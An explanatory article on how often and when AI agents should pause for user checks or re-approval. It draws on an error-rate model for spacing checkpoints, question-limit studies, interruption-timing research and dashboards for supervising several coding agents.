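Let the agent get each step wrong 20% of the time. If the user checks after each step, call the expected time for one step *V*. The user spends 10 seconds confirming. One time in five, they also inspect the step, wait for the agent to redo it and face the same check again:

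*V* = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + *V*)

This gives *V* = 28.75 seconds, or 57.5 seconds for both steps.

If the user checks only at the end, call the expected time *W*. There is a 20% chance that the first step is wrong, so that the agent has to redo both. There is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that only the second is wrong, so that the agent redoes one step and the user checks it:

*W* = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 120 + *W*) + 0.16 × (10 + 60 + 28.75)

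This gives *W* = 63.5 seconds, so the extra check is worthwhile. Repeating the calculation with a 5% error rate reverses the result:

| Error rate per step | Check after each step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57.5 seconds | 63.5 seconds |
| 5% | 27.9 seconds | 21.3 seconds |

For a longer task, the same assumptions lead to a rough rule. Let *n* be the number of steps between checks, *e* the error rate per step, *c* the time for a check, and *d* and *r* the times to inspect and redo one step. Checking costs *c*/*n* per step. An error means inspecting and redoing about half the interval on average, which costs about *e* × *n* × (*d* + *r*)/2 per step. The total is lowest when:

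*n* = √(2*c* / (*e* × (*d* + *r*)))

With the times from the example, the best interval between checks is about one step at a 20% error rate, two or three at 5%, five or six at 1%, and 17 or 18 at 0.1%. An agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes can take about twice as many steps between checks.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a 16-step image-editing task. Their model placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right, but only one check, at the end, when it got 99% right. About 15% of runs would still contain an error at 99%, but fixing those errors at the end would take less time than checking every run along the way. When the researchers made four steps in the middle less reliable than the rest, the model placed checks closer together there.

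### The experiment

For the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent whose speed and mistakes the researchers had fixed in advance. Each person did three kinds of task twice, once with checks placed by the model and once with a single check at the end:

| Task | Steps | Assumed success rate per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
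| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| The cooking game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

Overall, the average time fell 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because there were fewer steps to think about. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, while seven preferred a single check at the end. Most participants (77%) disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work.

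Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Library A fails at step 2 of 5, so an interruption then would be fairly worthwhile.

The 13.54% saving probably doesn't apply to current agents. Zhou and colleagues chose success rates to match agents from around 2025, which completed about 30% of the tasks in some multi-step benchmarks. Current agents are much more reliable, and under the paper's model, they need fewer checks. The main comparison also seems to include only runs with a mistake. Even at the assumed success rates, about a third of runs would have had no mistakes, and extra checks would only have slowed those runs down.

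The model also assumes that a user who checks a wrong result will notice the problem. People often approve things without looking closely, and some participants in the researchers' first study missed errors. A check that misses the mistake only wastes time. The model also counts only time, so it treats a mistaken payment like any other step that the agent can redo. The researchers suggest that future versions include factors other than time and require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

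The exact position of checks may matter less than their number. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checks. A product could therefore get most of the benefit by checking at a sensible interval, without estimating the error rate of every step.

### Asking because the plan has changed

The model schedules checks for mistakes. It doesn't trigger a check when the agent changes its plan, so library A could fail just after one check and long before the next. But the same reasoning can help decide whether to ask about a particular change. Let *q* be the chance that the user would object, *S* the time saved by learning this now instead of at the end, and *c* the cost of asking. The question is worthwhile if:

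*q* × *S* > *c*

Suppose a question about library A takes the developer two minutes to answer, and replacing the home-made code at the end would take an extra 20 minutes. The agent should ask if there is more than a 10% chance that the developer would object. A two-minute question isn't worthwhile if the agent has only given a test file a different name, even when the developer is sure to object, because the name takes only a minute to fix.

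Estimating *q* is difficult because the agent may not know what the developer would prefer. A product could avoid relying on that estimate by always asking about a few types of change, such as replacing a security library.

### Limiting the number of questions

A simpler approach is to give the agent a fixed limit on how many questions it can ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models doing customer-service tasks, with another model playing the customer. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

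The researchers scored each question's burden on the user as one point, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was unnecessary. Limiting agents to one, two or three questions reduced this burden by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively. Under the same limits, the agents kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking questions. They kept more of their overall task score, between 86% and 94%, because they could earn much of it without asking anything.

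Telling the agents to ask sparingly cut the cost by only 16%, so the harness probably needs to enforce a limit. But with a fixed limit, the login agent could use up its questions on file names and have none left when library A failed. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by having the agent review each question against a record of the user's earlier answers and drop any that the user had already answered or that it could look up itself. This cut the cost by another 13% with little effect on the score.

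Two annotators also compared conversations with the same number of questions. In 75% of the judgements that weren't ties, they found the one with the higher calculated burden more tiring. Unnecessary questions mattered much more than long ones. This suggests that an extra sentence about why library A failed would add little to the burden of a re-approval request, though the annotators were reading other people's conversations and weren't being interrupted in their own work.

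### Who decides when the interruption happens

The participants in the checking experiment had nothing to do except supervise the agent, but a developer who is writing something else loses more than the 10 seconds it takes to read a notice. *Oasis*, a December 2010 paper by Iqbal and Bailey, summarises earlier studies in which interruptions made people take up to 27% longer over a task and make up to twice as many errors. In other studies it cites, people took 10 to 25 minutes to get back to what they had been doing.

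If a check takes ten minutes of the user's time instead of ten seconds, the rough rule gives an interval of about 19 steps at a 5% error rate, rather than two or three. A product should therefore check less often when the user is busy with something else, unless a mistake would be serious.

Timing matters as well as frequency. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, had 36 people play a game in which they caught characters jumping from a building. A second task, matching shapes or colours, kept interrupting the game in one of four ways:

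| Method | When the interruption happens | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as it arises | Fastest response, but the most switching between tasks |
| Negotiated | The person sees a brief alert and chooses when to respond | Best performance in the game, but slower responses |
| Mediated | Software waits until the person seems less busy | Popular, but people found the timing hard to predict |
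| Scheduled | At fixed times, every 25 seconds in this study | Least switching, but the worst performance in the game |

Seventeen people liked negotiated interruptions best, but each of the other methods was the favourite of at least five. The game was also an extreme test, because it couldn't be paused and each four-and-a-half-minute session included 80 interruptions. So the ranking is more useful than the size of the differences, and even the ranking may not hold for office work.

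When an agent needs re-approval, negotiating the timing of the interruption seems the best fit. The agent pauses and shows the developer a small alert that library A has failed, and the developer opens the question when ready. Because the agent has paused, a slower response only delays the work. An immediate interruption makes more sense if something harmful is already happening and needs a quick response.

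### Waiting for a natural break

Software can also wait to interrupt until the user reaches a convenient point. For their 2005 study, *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, Iqbal and Bailey interrupted people at boundaries within a task where expected mental effort was low. People resumed their work faster and were less annoyed than when interruptions came at random or at boundaries with high expected effort.

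Iqbal and Bailey later built Oasis, a system that finds such moments by monitoring how someone uses the computer. It distinguishes three sizes of break. For a programmer, a fine break might be switching from editing code to testing it, a medium break moving to another file, and a coarse break leaving the program for something unrelated. Interruptions at larger breaks were less disruptive in their earlier experiments, but the user may have to wait longer for such a break.

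A notice shouldn't wait forever, though. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, a 2005 study of when to delay desktop notifications, covers a method called bounded deferral, which sets a maximum delay. The idea transfers easily to agent products. The login product could wait for the developer to finish editing a file, but show the question after five minutes even if the developer is still editing.

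Holding a notice until the end of a step lets the agent describe a finished piece of work and combine several small changes into one message. The notice may still arrive at a bad time for the user, since the agent may finish writing tests while the developer is halfway through a difficult email.

### Which notices can wait

Whether a notice can wait depends mainly on what the agent will do in the meantime. If later work depends on the answer, the agent should either stop or switch to something unrelated. For the login page, a product might handle changes like this:

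| Change | When to tell the developer |
|---|---|
| A test file has a different name | In the final report |
| The agent wrote the tests in a different order | At the end of the step, with any other small changes |
| Library A failed and the agent wants to write its own code | Before it writes the code, at the developer's next natural break |
| The new code needs a change to shared configuration | In the same question as library A, if the agent knows by then |

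Grouping questions saves time because it interrupts the developer only once. If getting back to work takes two minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds, three questions take seven and a half minutes when asked separately and three and a half when asked together. But a long batch is harder to answer well. Grouping works best when the questions are related, like those about the library and the configuration file, and the developer can answer each one separately.

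Notices that don't need an answer also need a place where users can read them later. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but this tended to feel like wasted time. Leaving was also a problem because participants couldn't predict how long the work would take and lost track of it while they were away. They wanted help that stayed in the background and didn't interrupt them with pop-ups.

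Pu and colleagues therefore built Sidecar, a side chat that lists decisions the agent has made without being told to. In a 16-person study, it helped participants notice things they had forgotten to specify, and they spent less time switching to other activities. It also increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how its suggestions related to the main task. A panel like this could hold the minor login changes until the developer wanted to look, but the question about library A would still need a blocking notice.

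### Several agents at once

Interruptions quickly become more disruptive when one person supervises several agents. If three agents each ask a question every half hour, a question arrives every ten minutes on average. Someone who needs ten minutes to get back to their own work after each question would get very little of it done.

On the other hand, an agent may sit idle because nobody has noticed its question. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once, most commonly three. Errors and requests for clarification needed the fastest response, but they were also the events the developers missed most consistently. Some discovered that an agent was stuck only when they happened to return to it.

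The researchers built a dashboard with a card for each task. When an agent needs the developer, its card turns yellow and blinks, and the agent's question appears beside the card. The developer opens that agent's terminal to answer. This design is close to negotiated interruption, because the question is easy to see but doesn't take over the screen.

In a trial, 16 developers worked on two sets of six small coding tasks, one with the new tool and one without it. With the tool, their average rating for noticing when an agent had finished or needed them was 6.19 out of 7, compared with 3.63 without it. Their average rating for the effort of keeping track was 2.75 instead of 4.63, and they completed an average of 5.69 tasks instead of 4.19. The tool also helped them plan the work and avoid conflicts between agents, so these improvements can't be attributed to the dashboard alone.

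The developers didn't feel significantly more in control or report significantly more success in redirecting the agents. The dashboard showed them where to look, but they still had to understand the work well enough to give a useful answer. For the login page, a yellow card with only the words "Needs input" would get the developer to the right terminal. Replacing those words with "Library A failed; write our own rate limiter?" would also help them decide whether to go there before answering the other agents.
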